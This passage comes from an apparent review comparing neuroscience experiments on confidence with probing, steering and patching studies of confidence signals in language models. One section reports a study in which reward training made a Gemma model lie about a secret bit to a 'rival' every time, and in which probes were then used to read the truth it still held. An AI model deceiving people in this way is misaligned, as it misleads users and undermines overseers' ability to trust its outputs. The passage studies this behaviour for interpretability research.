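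But these monkeys never reported their confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge that the monkeys may not have used the information at all, and that the signal could reflect expected reward. The visual system offers an example of unused information. Some neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to a mismatch between the two eyes' images that produces no coherent impression of depth (Cicmil and Krug, 2015, *Playing the electric light orchestra*).

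### Changing the evidence

Fetsch and his colleagues tested whether confidence depends on the same evidence as the choice by stimulating two motion-sensitive areas of visual cortex, MT and its neighbour MST. Nearby neurons in these areas respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, so a weak current through an electrode can bias the signal toward that direction. The researchers applied the current at 63 sites, on half of the more than 53,000 trials.

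The current made the monkeys take the sure bet slightly less often overall, whereas they would have taken it more often if the current had simply confused them. When the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction, the current made the monkeys choose that direction more often and take the sure bet less often. When the dots moved the opposite way, the current made them take the sure bet more often. Sites with larger shifts in choices also tended to have larger shifts in betting, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 63 sites.

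A first-order system should behave this way. Suppose that, in Fleming and Daw's formula, stimulation shifts every sample by 0.5 towards "right". The same shift can raise confidence, lower it or change the answer, depending on the sample. A sample of 0.4 becomes 0.9, and confidence in "right" rises from 69% to 86%. A sample of −1.2 becomes −0.7, so the answer is still "left" but confidence falls from 92% to 80%. A sample of −0.4 becomes 0.1, which changes the answer from "left" with 69% confidence to "right" with 55%.

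The researchers tested this explanation with a model in which a single running total of evidence determines both the chosen direction and the bet. They estimated the effect of the current from the bets alone, and the model predicted how the current would change the monkeys' choices of direction. In 42 other sessions, they added real motion to the display instead of using the current, and the shifts were similar. To check that the bets could reveal a general loss of confidence, they raised the current tenfold at eight sites, which activated neurons with many different preferences. Accuracy fell, and the monkeys took the sure bet on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

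These results show that activity in MT and MST supplies evidence that affects confidence, but not that either area represents confidence. The same caution applies to language models, because an intervention that strengthens or weakens a model's evidence for an answer should change its confidence even if the intervention doesn't act directly on a confidence signal.

### Changing confidence without changing the choice

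An intervention that changes confidence without changing the choice would be better evidence for a separate confidence signal. Lak and colleagues found one when they inactivated rats' orbitofrontal cortex. The rats sorted odours as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer reflected confidence properly. If the region had supplied the evidence about the smell, accuracy should have fallen too.

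A more mundane explanation is that orbitofrontal cortex controls waiting. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* reports that stimulating serotonin inputs to this region makes animals wait longer, and cites earlier work in which lesions or inactivation impaired the control of waiting. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, trained mice to listen for a change in a sound. The mice responded later in blocks where the same sounds predicted reward less reliably. Inactivating orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment and produced more responses that looked like lapses. The region may therefore help adapt timing to reliability in general, not only to confidence in a finished choice.

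Looking for a signal that also appears in other tasks can help separate confidence from waiting. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that a confidence signal suited to metacognition should arise regardless of the source of the information and guide several kinds of behaviour. They report such a signal in orbitofrontal neurons. This makes it less plausible that the orbitofrontal cortex has a role only in waiting, but the inactivation experiment measured only waiting.

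*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to distinguish a change in patience from a change in confidence. Rats judged whether a striped pattern hidden in visual noise was horizontal or vertical, then waited for a possible reward. The researchers used a drug to silence neurons in either the basolateral amygdala, which contributes to learning about rewards, or the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Neither treatment significantly changed the rats' accuracy or reaction times.

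Silencing the amygdala shortened waits by about 4.6 seconds on average, but the rats still waited longer for clearer patterns, and their waiting times distinguished right choices from wrong ones about as well as before. Silencing the cingulate cortex lengthened waits by about 3.5 seconds, but the clarity of the pattern then had little effect on them. The rats' metacognitive efficiency also fell by 0.24. This measure compares how well waiting times separate right from wrong choices with how well the rat tells the patterns apart.

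The full results suggest that the amygdala affected the rats' patience, while the cingulate cortex helped match how long they waited to the evidence. The average wait alone would have suggested that silencing the amygdala made the rats less confident and silencing the cingulate cortex made them more confident. Steering experiments on language models can be misread in the same way. If steering lowers every confidence rating by 20 points, it may have changed how the model expresses confidence without changing its estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct.

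The amygdala did matter when rats used confidence to learn a new rule, which a test based on waiting alone would have missed. Stolyarova's team later reversed the rule linking patterns to responses. For each rat, they used a type of pattern that had produced either long or short waits, and they matched the two types for accuracy. Rats given the long-wait patterns learned the new rule faster, but silencing either region removed this advantage.

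Even without the drug, Stolyarova's rats waited longer for clearer patterns after both errors and correct choices, while Lak's rats waited less after errors on easier trials. The human ratings that Zylberberg and Shadlen used for comparison also rose with motion strength after errors. Lower confidence after errors on easier trials is therefore useful evidence of a confidence signal, but its absence doesn't rule one out.

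*Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2015) used magnetic pulses to disturb people's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Stimulating the representation of the response a person had *not* chosen lowered confidence in correct answers but did not change visual discrimination. People's confidence about what they saw thus depended partly on the movement they used to report it. This fits Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a person's own action counts as evidence about whether the decision was right.

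A perturbation that changes confidence but not choices shows that confidence depends on some process that the choice does not need. It does not prove that the brain has separate *evidence* for confidence. A brain could use a single sample of evidence for both, with the sample's sign determining the choice and its size determining the confidence. Damage to the part that processes the size would then disrupt confidence but not the choice. Some researchers call noise that affects only the later step of computing confidence "metacognitive noise". *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* lists arousal, fatigue and the influence of previous trials among the proposed sources of this noise.

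In a convincing dissociation, therefore, the choices and their accuracy should stay the same while confidence becomes better or worse at separating right choices from wrong ones. A change in average confidence is not enough. For language models, keeping the choices the same can be too easy, because an intervention made after the model has written its answer cannot change the text of that answer. Researchers would also need to check whether the model would still give the same answer if asked again, since the intervention may have changed which answer it represents as correct.

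### Redundancy and compensation

Interventions can also miss a signal that the brain uses. In 2016 Katz and colleagues inactivated LIP in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. This left the monkeys' decisions largely unaffected, even though activity in LIP predicts them. Zylberberg and Shadlen later decoded correctness from the same area, so their decoder alone is weak evidence that monkeys use the decoded signal. But Katz's team tested decisions rather than confidence, and the brain may use LIP for only one of them.

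Another possible reason for such a result is that other areas may carry the same information. The outcome may also depend on which neurons an experimenter silences. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, give an example from memory research. Broad inactivation of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, impaired the formation of memories but often left recall intact. Silencing only the 6–9% of its cells that had been active during learning did impair recall, while silencing a similar number of other cells did not. Denny and colleagues therefore prefer to ask under what conditions an area is necessary, rather than whether it is.

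In *compensation*, unlike redundancy, the system changes how it works after the intervention. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) may have observed an example in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They made small clusters of MT neurons sensitive to red light, so that a laser would suppress them, and tested two monkeys on the dot task with a sure bet. Suppression should have the opposite effect to the 2014 electrical stimulation, and at first it did. During the first 500 trials of long sessions, it shifted choices as much as a 3.5-point change in the percentage of dots moving together would, and bets as much as a 3.8-point change.

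Later in the same sessions, both effects had nearly disappeared, even though the laser was suppressing the neurons as strongly as before, if anything more so. Even early in a session, the laser had little effect when the dots stayed on screen for more than about 350 milliseconds. The monkeys could not have prepared for the longer displays, because short and long ones came in random order.

The researchers suggest that later brain areas stopped relying on the suppressed neurons and used other sources of evidence, though they call this explanation speculative. Learning from lost rewards is an unlikely cause, because the monkeys earned about 4% more reward with the laser on. When each session was analysed as a whole, most showed no reliable effect on behaviour. A less careful analysis could have led the researchers to conclude that MT was irrelevant to the task, despite strong evidence that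 it matters.

### Side effects and unnatural activity

The opposite error is to conclude from an effect that the silenced area normally performs the task. In 2015 Otchy and colleagues showed how this error can arise, using rats that had learned to press a lever in a precise rhythm. Briefly silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent damage to the same area could still perform it. The motor cortex was not essential to the skill, but silencing it suddenly interfered with the areas that were.

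*Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (Allen, Singer and Boyden, 2015) describes a plausible mechanism. Many neurons fire steadily and help keep the areas they connect to within their working range. Silencing these neurons can push those areas out of it, even if the silenced neurons carried no information about the task. After a permanent lesion, the remaining areas have time to adjust.

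Silencing some neurons can make others more active. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, used light to suppress a small patch of monkeys' primary visual cortex and recorded about 0.3 millimetres away, beyond the light's direct reach. Of the 214 recordings affected there, 42.5% showed less activity at every level of image contrast, and the other 57.5% showed more activity at some or all levels. The researchers reproduced the whole range of responses in a simple simulation by varying how strongly each neuron's local inputs responded to the image.

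These side effects were related to behaviour. In ten sessions where most of the affected nearby neurons were also suppressed, the monkeys reported seeing the faintest pattern on 9% of trials with the light on, compared with 20% without it. In the other eleven sessions, where nearby responses were mixed, the light did not consistently change the monkeys' reports. Recordings from the target alone would have shown the same suppression in both groups and could not have explained the difference.

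Interventions can also create activity that never occurs naturally. Neurons in a circuit tend to rise and fall together, so their natural activity covers only a small part of the range that would be possible if each varied independently. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, distinguish changes within this natural range from changes outside it. Most electrical and light-based stimulation falls outside it, because the experimenter does not control each neuron separately. Such experiments can show what a circuit is able to do, but a strange response may be weak evidence of how the circuit normally works. Denny and colleagues describe how activating most cells in the dentate gyrus impaired memory, while activating the 4–6% that had been active during learning made animals behave as if they remembered.

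### What carries over to language models

Some of these problems are specific to brains. Light heats tissue, and the proteins that make neurons respond to light can affect the health of those cells. An experimenter records a few hundred neurons and must guess what the rest are doing. In a language model with open weights, a researcher can read every activation, change one exactly, and then restore it. Replaying an identical prompt also rules out differences in attention or fatigue.

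Redundancy is also a problem in language models, and Kumaran and colleagues suspected it in their own ablations. Researchers can remove several sites at once far more easily in a model than in a brain, but they must first find all the redundant ones.

The problem of unnatural activity also applies to language models, since a steering vector can push an activation to a value that no ordinary prompt produces. Researchers can address this better than neuroscientists can. They can record activations from many ordinary prompts and check whether the altered one falls within that range, or they can copy in an activation that the model produced itself. A copied activation can still be unnatural in combination with the activations around it, for example if it signals doubt about one answer while they represent a different answer.

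Compensation is only partly a concern in language models. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so an intervention cannot slowly lose its effect over hundreds of separate prompts, as the laser did over hundreds of trials. Later layers may still respond to the loss of one signal by relying more on another, if training has given them a way to do so. This would happen within a single run, without any learning, and could hide the importance of the removed site.

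If researchers retrain a model after removing a signal, the model may slowly adapt to the loss, which raises the same question of interpretation as Otchy's lesioned rats. If the retrained model still reported its confidence accurately, that would show that it can do so without the original signal, but it might have used the signal before the removal.

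## What can a probe show, and what can it not?

Zylberberg and Shadlen could predict from a monkey's neurons whether its choice was right, but they could not tell whether the monkey used that information. The same doubt applies to probes on language models. But probes are much easier to build for language models than for monkeys, and researchers have built enough of them to test several rival explanations of why they work.

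### Building a confidence probe

Researchers first have a model answer a set of questions, then give each answer a label for the probe to predict, usually whether the answer is correct. Grading thousands of answers for correctness takes care. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared three automatic graders and found that probes trained on another language model's grades had the highest AUROC. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, warn that a keyword-matching grader can create a signal where there was none. Its grades depend partly on how an answer is worded, and activations carry information about wording.

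Researchers must also choose a token position and a layer. A probe at the last token of the question can only predict how well the model will do, while one placed after the answer can assess the answer itself. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) set aside 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer. Choosing it on the final test questions would have inflated the score, because the layer that scores best on a set of questions does so partly by chance. The probes did poorly in early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network.

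The remaining questions go into a training set and a test set. If the model answered each question several times, all its answers to one question must go into the same set, or the probe could succeed by recognising the question. The probe itself can be very simple. Moreno Cencerrado's team averaged the activations that preceded correct answers, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and those that preceded wrong ones, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. They scored a new activation by its position along the line between the two averages:

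$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. Training on 160 questions already gave robust results, and 2,560 questions did as well as 48,540. The information is therefore easy to extract, but so might be information about how famous each question's subject is.

### What the label makes the probe measure

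Probes can also be trained on labels other than correctness. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used the agreement among a model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. This "semantic entropy" is 0.72 bits if eight answers are Paris and two are Lyon, and zero if all ten are Paris. They then trained a probe to predict from a single activation whether semantic entropy was high or low, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They also argue that semantic entropy should be easier to predict from activations than correctness, because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

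A third option is to predict the confidence that the model states when asked. The three labels often agree, but some questions separate them:

| Case | Correctness | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular myth that the model always repeats | Wrong | High | Probably high |
| "Name a fruit" | Right | Low | Probably high |
| An obscure fact, asked of a model trained to sound assured | Usually wrong | Low | High |

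A probe trained on one column will appear to make mistakes when scored against another, even if it predicts its own target perfectly. Researchers who want to know the model's confidence have reason to prefer agreement or stated confidence as a label, but problem difficulty can affect both. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) examined only maths problems of known difficulty that a model had solved, and found that semantic entropy was still higher on those the reference population found harder. A probe for semantic entropy could therefore learn to recognise problems that are hard for everyone.

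### Do probes carry over to new subjects?

The idea of reading a model's knowledge from its internal state became prominent with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". The researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them that the share can be high even when the model is guessing. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

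Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on maths word problems and 0.61 on filling in a missing word. Training on more kinds of task raised all these scores, including the score for word problems, which the added tasks did not include.

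One example from Kadavath and colleagues is hard to explain by fame. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave 78%. The article supplied the answer without making the subject any more famous. Extra text alone does not explain the increase either, since hints taken from other maths problems lowered the model's P(IK). However, the researchers had retrained the whole model, not just a probe on top of it, so the training may have created an estimate that the original model lacked.

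Moreno Cencerrado's team read the models' activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and did not change the models. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used trivia questions to fit a direction in the activations, then tested it on five other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate model's numerical summary of the question text. This summary contained no information about the model being tested.

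| Test questions | AUROC from activations | AUROC from question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medal winners | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the question text was a better predictor than the activations for five of the six models, so the activation probe's success there is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Activations were the better predictor on new subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a real and transferable signal of the model's own competence.

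A signal of how familiar a name is would also carry over from trivia to people and cities. As evidence for confidence, the study notes that the highest-scoring correct answers concerned very well-known people. For one model, these were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe that detected fame would pick out the same answers. The arithmetic result is better evidence, because questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" contain no names. Even there, long numbers might register as unfamiliar, much as rare names do. The failure on word problems fits both explanations, since the difficulty may lie in steps the model has not yet begun.

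More recent tests of transfer are mostly discouraging. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, and between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth. The scores on the fourth were worse than guessing, although a new probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99. Training on three datasets together raised scores on unseen ones by 23 to 42 points in the models the paper describes, presumably because cues that work in only one dataset then no longer help. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found better transfer between two sets of maths problems, one much harder than the other, with little loss of accuracy in either direction. This is a milder test because both sets were mathematics.

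In the largest comparison, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each method by how much the remaining answers improve when the ones it rates least reliable are thrown out, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data. This fell to 0.46 when the probe was trained on several other datasets, and to 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability that the model gave to its whole answer needs no training and scored 0.57 throughout. Of eleven trained methods tested on two models, only one beat this probability on unfamiliar data, by 0.02 and for only one of the models. That method combined a probe with a measure that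 needs no training.

Stacey and colleagues point out that the information was still present, because probes trained on the new data still worked. The relation between activations and correctness had changed. The original probes may have learned cues specific to their datasets, or a model may hold separate estimates for separate kinds of task. Kossen's team reported that probes trained on semantic entropy transferred to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness. This is some reason to think that training on correctness labels makes a probe more likely to learn dataset-specific cues.

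### How far fame alone can take a probe

Suppose a model answers 500 questions on famous subjects and gets 90% right, then answers 500 on obscure subjects and gets 30% right. A probe reads only whether the subject is famous. There are 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, which make 240,000 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score when it concerns a famous subject and the wrong one an obscure subject, which happens in 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs. Another 75,000 pairs are ties, because both answers concern subjects of the same kind. The AUROC is

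$$\frac{157{,}500 + \tfrac{1}{2}(75{,}000)}{240{,}000} = 0.81.$$

This would count as a good result in most of the studies above, but the AUROC within each group is only 0.50, as it was with the novelists.

The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. With 900 famous subjects and 100 obscure ones, it falls to 0.70, even though the model, the probe and the accuracy on each kind of subject stay the same. A difference in AUROC between two datasets can therefore reflect how widely difficulty varies within each one.

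*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on the activations with a baseline that used the question's category and a few features of the prompt. There were three categories of question, with correct answers 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the baseline overall, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions alone. Both differences were within the noise.

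If a model got every famous question right and every obscure one wrong, fame and correctness would have identical labels, and the data could not show which one a probe had learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this situation with probes for truth and named it "perfect aliasing". In Jayabahu's game, the instructions tell a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time.

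Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit in conversations with the ally, then tested it on conversations with the rival. Its AUROC was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. The probe may have learned to read the answer the model was supposed to give, which is always identical to the true bit in conversations with the ally. Such a probe would fit the training data just as well but be wrong about every rival. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, so that the two labels sometimes differed, it read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, which suggests that the model still represented the truth in conversations with the rival.

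Testing on held-out examples does not solve this problem if the examples come from the same source as the training data. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with an ally. When both were tested on the same set of conversations with a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Controls for simpler explanations

Probes may memorise their training examples, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks with random labels to check for this. In the fame example, a researcher would give each subject a random label and use it for every question about that subject. If the probe predicts these labels on test questions, it must be recognising subjects it saw in training. The control is worth running because, with 4,096 numbers per activation and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit almost any labels on its training data.

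A probe that only detected fame would still pass the random-label test, because it would score 0.81 on the real labels and about 0.50 on random ones. Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test compares a probe with what an observer could predict without looking inside the model. They asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with four billion parameters, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for activations. The text features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments. For predictions made before the model answered, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than every activation probe on new kinds of argument.

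For factual questions, the obvious features to match are popularity, length and topic. Ashuach and colleagues instead stripped questions down to their names and nouns. This preserved much of the ability to predict correctness, which suggests that the predictions depended largely on familiarity with the subject. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of tip-of-the-tongue failures in language models, predicted failures from word frequency, length and similar features, with an AUROC of about 0.60 in English and 0.74 in Chinese. Probes on activations ranged from 0.58 to 0.72. Asking the model whether its answer was correct, and using the probability it gave to "true", worked better than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84.

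Matching works best when the answers being compared are to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers in this way. Activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline of length, log-probability and difficulty when answers to all questions were ranked together, but they could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. No measure of topic or fame could do that, since both are the same for every attempt. However, the attempts differ in what the model has already written, so the probe might be detecting signs of trouble in the text.

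### Is there anything beyond the output probabilities?

Another common control asks how much activations add to what the model's output already reveals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, defined this gain as

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

Here $H$ is the score from an activation probe, and the baseline $S^*$ combines the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated samples. The experiments used two models and cybersecurity questions. When the models had to recall the official codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses, activations added 0.002 and 0.004 over the baseline. On multiple-choice questions they added 0.029 and 0.060, but the larger gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response.

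Activations added very little on recall, partly because there was little room to improve. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if its code did not exist, and for one model the code alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.98. Yet activations on their own had predicted errors better on recall than on multiple choice, so a probe's high score is a poor guide to how much new information it supplies.

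If a model represents its confidence and that confidence shapes its output, the output probabilities should contain much of the same information. A probe's small gain over log-probabilities is therefore compatible with a first-order confidence signal, though it is evidence against a separate, second-order one. A small gain over fame or prompt length suggests that the probe may not be reading confidence at all. Li and colleagues put both kinds of information into their main baseline, so their headline figures cannot distinguish these cases. Kumaran and colleagues designed a regression that treats them separately. It tests a probe just after the answer against log-probability, verbal confidence, and the share of 20 sampled answers that were correct, a measure of how well the model knows that question.

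Villuri's team show that a model's output probabilities can contain much of what a probe finds, even when the model's answers don't reflect it. They tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could judge if each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model output "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, at 0.89. The model's answers were wrong half the time because its scores for "yes" were too high throughout. Moving the threshold, with no access to activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the yes–no gap was only 0.01.

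### Whose uncertainty is it?

A probe that passes all these controls might still be detecting how hard a question is for language models in general. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted a model's failures with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, far better than a probe on the model's own activations. *Knowing Without Naming* concludes that its probe is useful for catching errors but is not evidence of self-knowledge. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison is demanding, because the other models' failure rate comes from observed answers to each item, while the probe has to predict failure. A weak probe could still contain some information specific to its own model, which could be tested by adding the probe to the other models' results and checking whether the prediction improves.

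In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. They trained two models of the same design on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. They also retrained each model to predict the other's success. For predicting A's success, starting from either model gave an AUROC of 0.863. For predicting B's, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. The effect of self-knowledge was small in three of these four comparisons and absent in the other.

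Ashuach and colleagues also found only a small self-prediction advantage in unmodified models, on factual questions where two models disagreed. On two large trivia sets, the advantage averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC across layers and reached 0.08 at the best layer. It was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a fact or failing to. On one set of school maths problems, another model's activations were usually a better predictor than the model's own.

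The advantage is even smaller than those figures suggest. The percentages reported alongside them imply that, on the larger trivia set, a model's own activations predicted its success with an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 where the models disagreed. A probe on another model is also at a disadvantage there, because one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any signal the probe picks up about that other model's own success lowers its score. The result still indicates that models hold some private information about their factual knowledge, since a probe could not pick up such a signal from either model if neither had one. It does not support the idea that most of what correctness probes detect is private. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports a similar result for problem difficulty. Probes on four models ranked problems almost identically, and surface features of the text explained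 about half of the variation in the probes' outputs.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Information can remain in an activation without affecting the model's output. Each layer of a typical language model adds its result to the vector it receives, so traces of earlier steps persist unless a later layer cancels them. Later layers respond to some directions in that vector and hardly at all to others. In an activation with just two numbers, for example, the first might determine the model's answer while the second is left over from processing a name. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though changing it would have no effect on the answer.

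In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced a test for this, which they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model. They then removed the probe's direction $w$ from every activation,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and repeated the process with new probes until none could read the property. Finally they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

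Applied to confidence, the method would test whether a model can still report or act on its confidence once no linear probe can read it. If the labels confuse confidence with fame, the method will also erase information about fame, and any damage to the model's behaviour could come from losing either one. Information about confidence that only a nonlinear probe could read might also survive, so an absence of damage would not show that the model doesn't use its confidence.

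Jayabahu tested the perfect truth probe by adding its direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. If the model were using that direction to choose its answers, a large enough addition should have changed them. At the layers and strengths tested, up to 1.35 times the typical length of an activation, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. One likely reason is that the prompt stated the bit. The probe may have detected a copy of the bit left over from the prompt, while the model used another trace of it to answer.

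Something similar could happen with confidence probes, since a question also states the name of its subject, and a trace of how common that name is could persist in the same way. A change can even spread through a model without affecting what it does. In the steering test from *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, probes on later layers detected the steering even though the length of the model's reasoning did not change.

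Negative results like this depend on how large a vector is added. In a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, Jayabahu added a vector 2.18 times as long as a typical activation, well beyond anything tried on Gemma. When the secret bit was 1, the model then told the rival the truth 57% of the time. This does not prove that the model normally uses the direction, because Jayabahu added the same vector in every conversation, which may just have biased the model towards answering "1".

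## Does changing the internal signal change the confidence a model reports?

Steering barely affected Jayabahu's lying Gemma model, even though a probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly. Interventions have changed stated confidence much more clearly. In the most detailed study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B in five ways while it rated its own answers.

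The model first answered trivia questions in a few words and got 77% right. The researchers then put each question and answer in a new prompt, which described the answer as one the model had given before. After the answer, the prompt had a newline, instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning, and finally "Confidence:". The ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71.

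### Stored or computed on request?

Kumaran's team compared two accounts of how the model arrives at a confidence rating. In the first, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only at the final token of the prompt, when it has to give a rating. In the second, it computes its confidence as it finishes processing the answer, stores the result, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

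Adding a confidence vector at the newline just after the answer, the *post-answer position*, can help to show whether a model stores its confidence there or computes it on request, because the activation at that position cannot depend on the later request. If the model stores its confidence there, the vector should change the rating, and it should do so at earlier layers than the same intervention at the final token, because storage has to come before retrieval. If the model computes confidence on request, the vector should have no effect, because no later computation would use it as confidence. Steering at the final token should change the rating in either case.

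The researchers did not intervene while the model was writing its original answers. They argue that this makes no difference because an activation depends only on the text before it, but that text differed between the two prompts. The original prompt began with the confidence instructions, while the new one began by announcing an earlier answer, which might itself lead the model to assess that answer. The experiments can therefore show that the model evaluates an answer before the prompt asks for a rating, but not that it does so every time it answers a question.

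### Steering and its controls

To make a steering vector, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers, but it could still encode how famous the subjects were.

They scaled the vector to 6% or 15% of the typical length of an activation and added it at each layer and position on 200 other questions. At the post-answer position, steering in one direction raised stated confidence and steering in the other lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. The largest effects at the final token came later, at layers 30 to 35, which is the order the storage account predicts.

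Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline. This is a useful control because that token can draw on the same question and answer, and probes could decode confidence there too. Steering also failed at the first token of the answer but worked at the last one. The researchers focused on the newline because steering at the last answer token could change the answer itself as well as the model's confidence in it.

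Kumaran and his co-authors report that their interventions kept activations within the natural range, but by their own measurements the stronger steering did not. They compared activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At layer 25, 95% of pairs of ordinary activations at the post-answer position had a similarity of at least 0.998. Activations under weaker steering stayed within that range, with a similarity of 0.999 to the originals, but strong steering lowered the similarity to between 0.992 and 0.994. An equally unusual change at the next token had no effect, so unnaturalness alone probably does not explain the result. But an unnatural activation could be more disruptive at a position that later layers rely on.

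### Restoring and removing the signal

The patching experiment used 200 answers that the model had rated highly. Replacing the answer tokens with averages from other trials reduced the model's stated confidence to the lowest class. The researchers then restored one original activation at a time and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

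where $c$ is stated confidence. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered −1.4%. If the original rating was 0.85 and corruption reduced it to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final token in late layers recovered nearly everything, but this is unsurprising because the model produces its rating directly from that activation.

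In the opposite test, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the post-answer activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. The same replacement at the next token had no effect.

Neither experiment shows that the position holds *confidence*. The restored activation came from a run in which the model could read the answer, so the activation might have contained a copy of the answer. Later layers could then have computed a rating from scratch using that copy, and removing it would also disrupt the rating.

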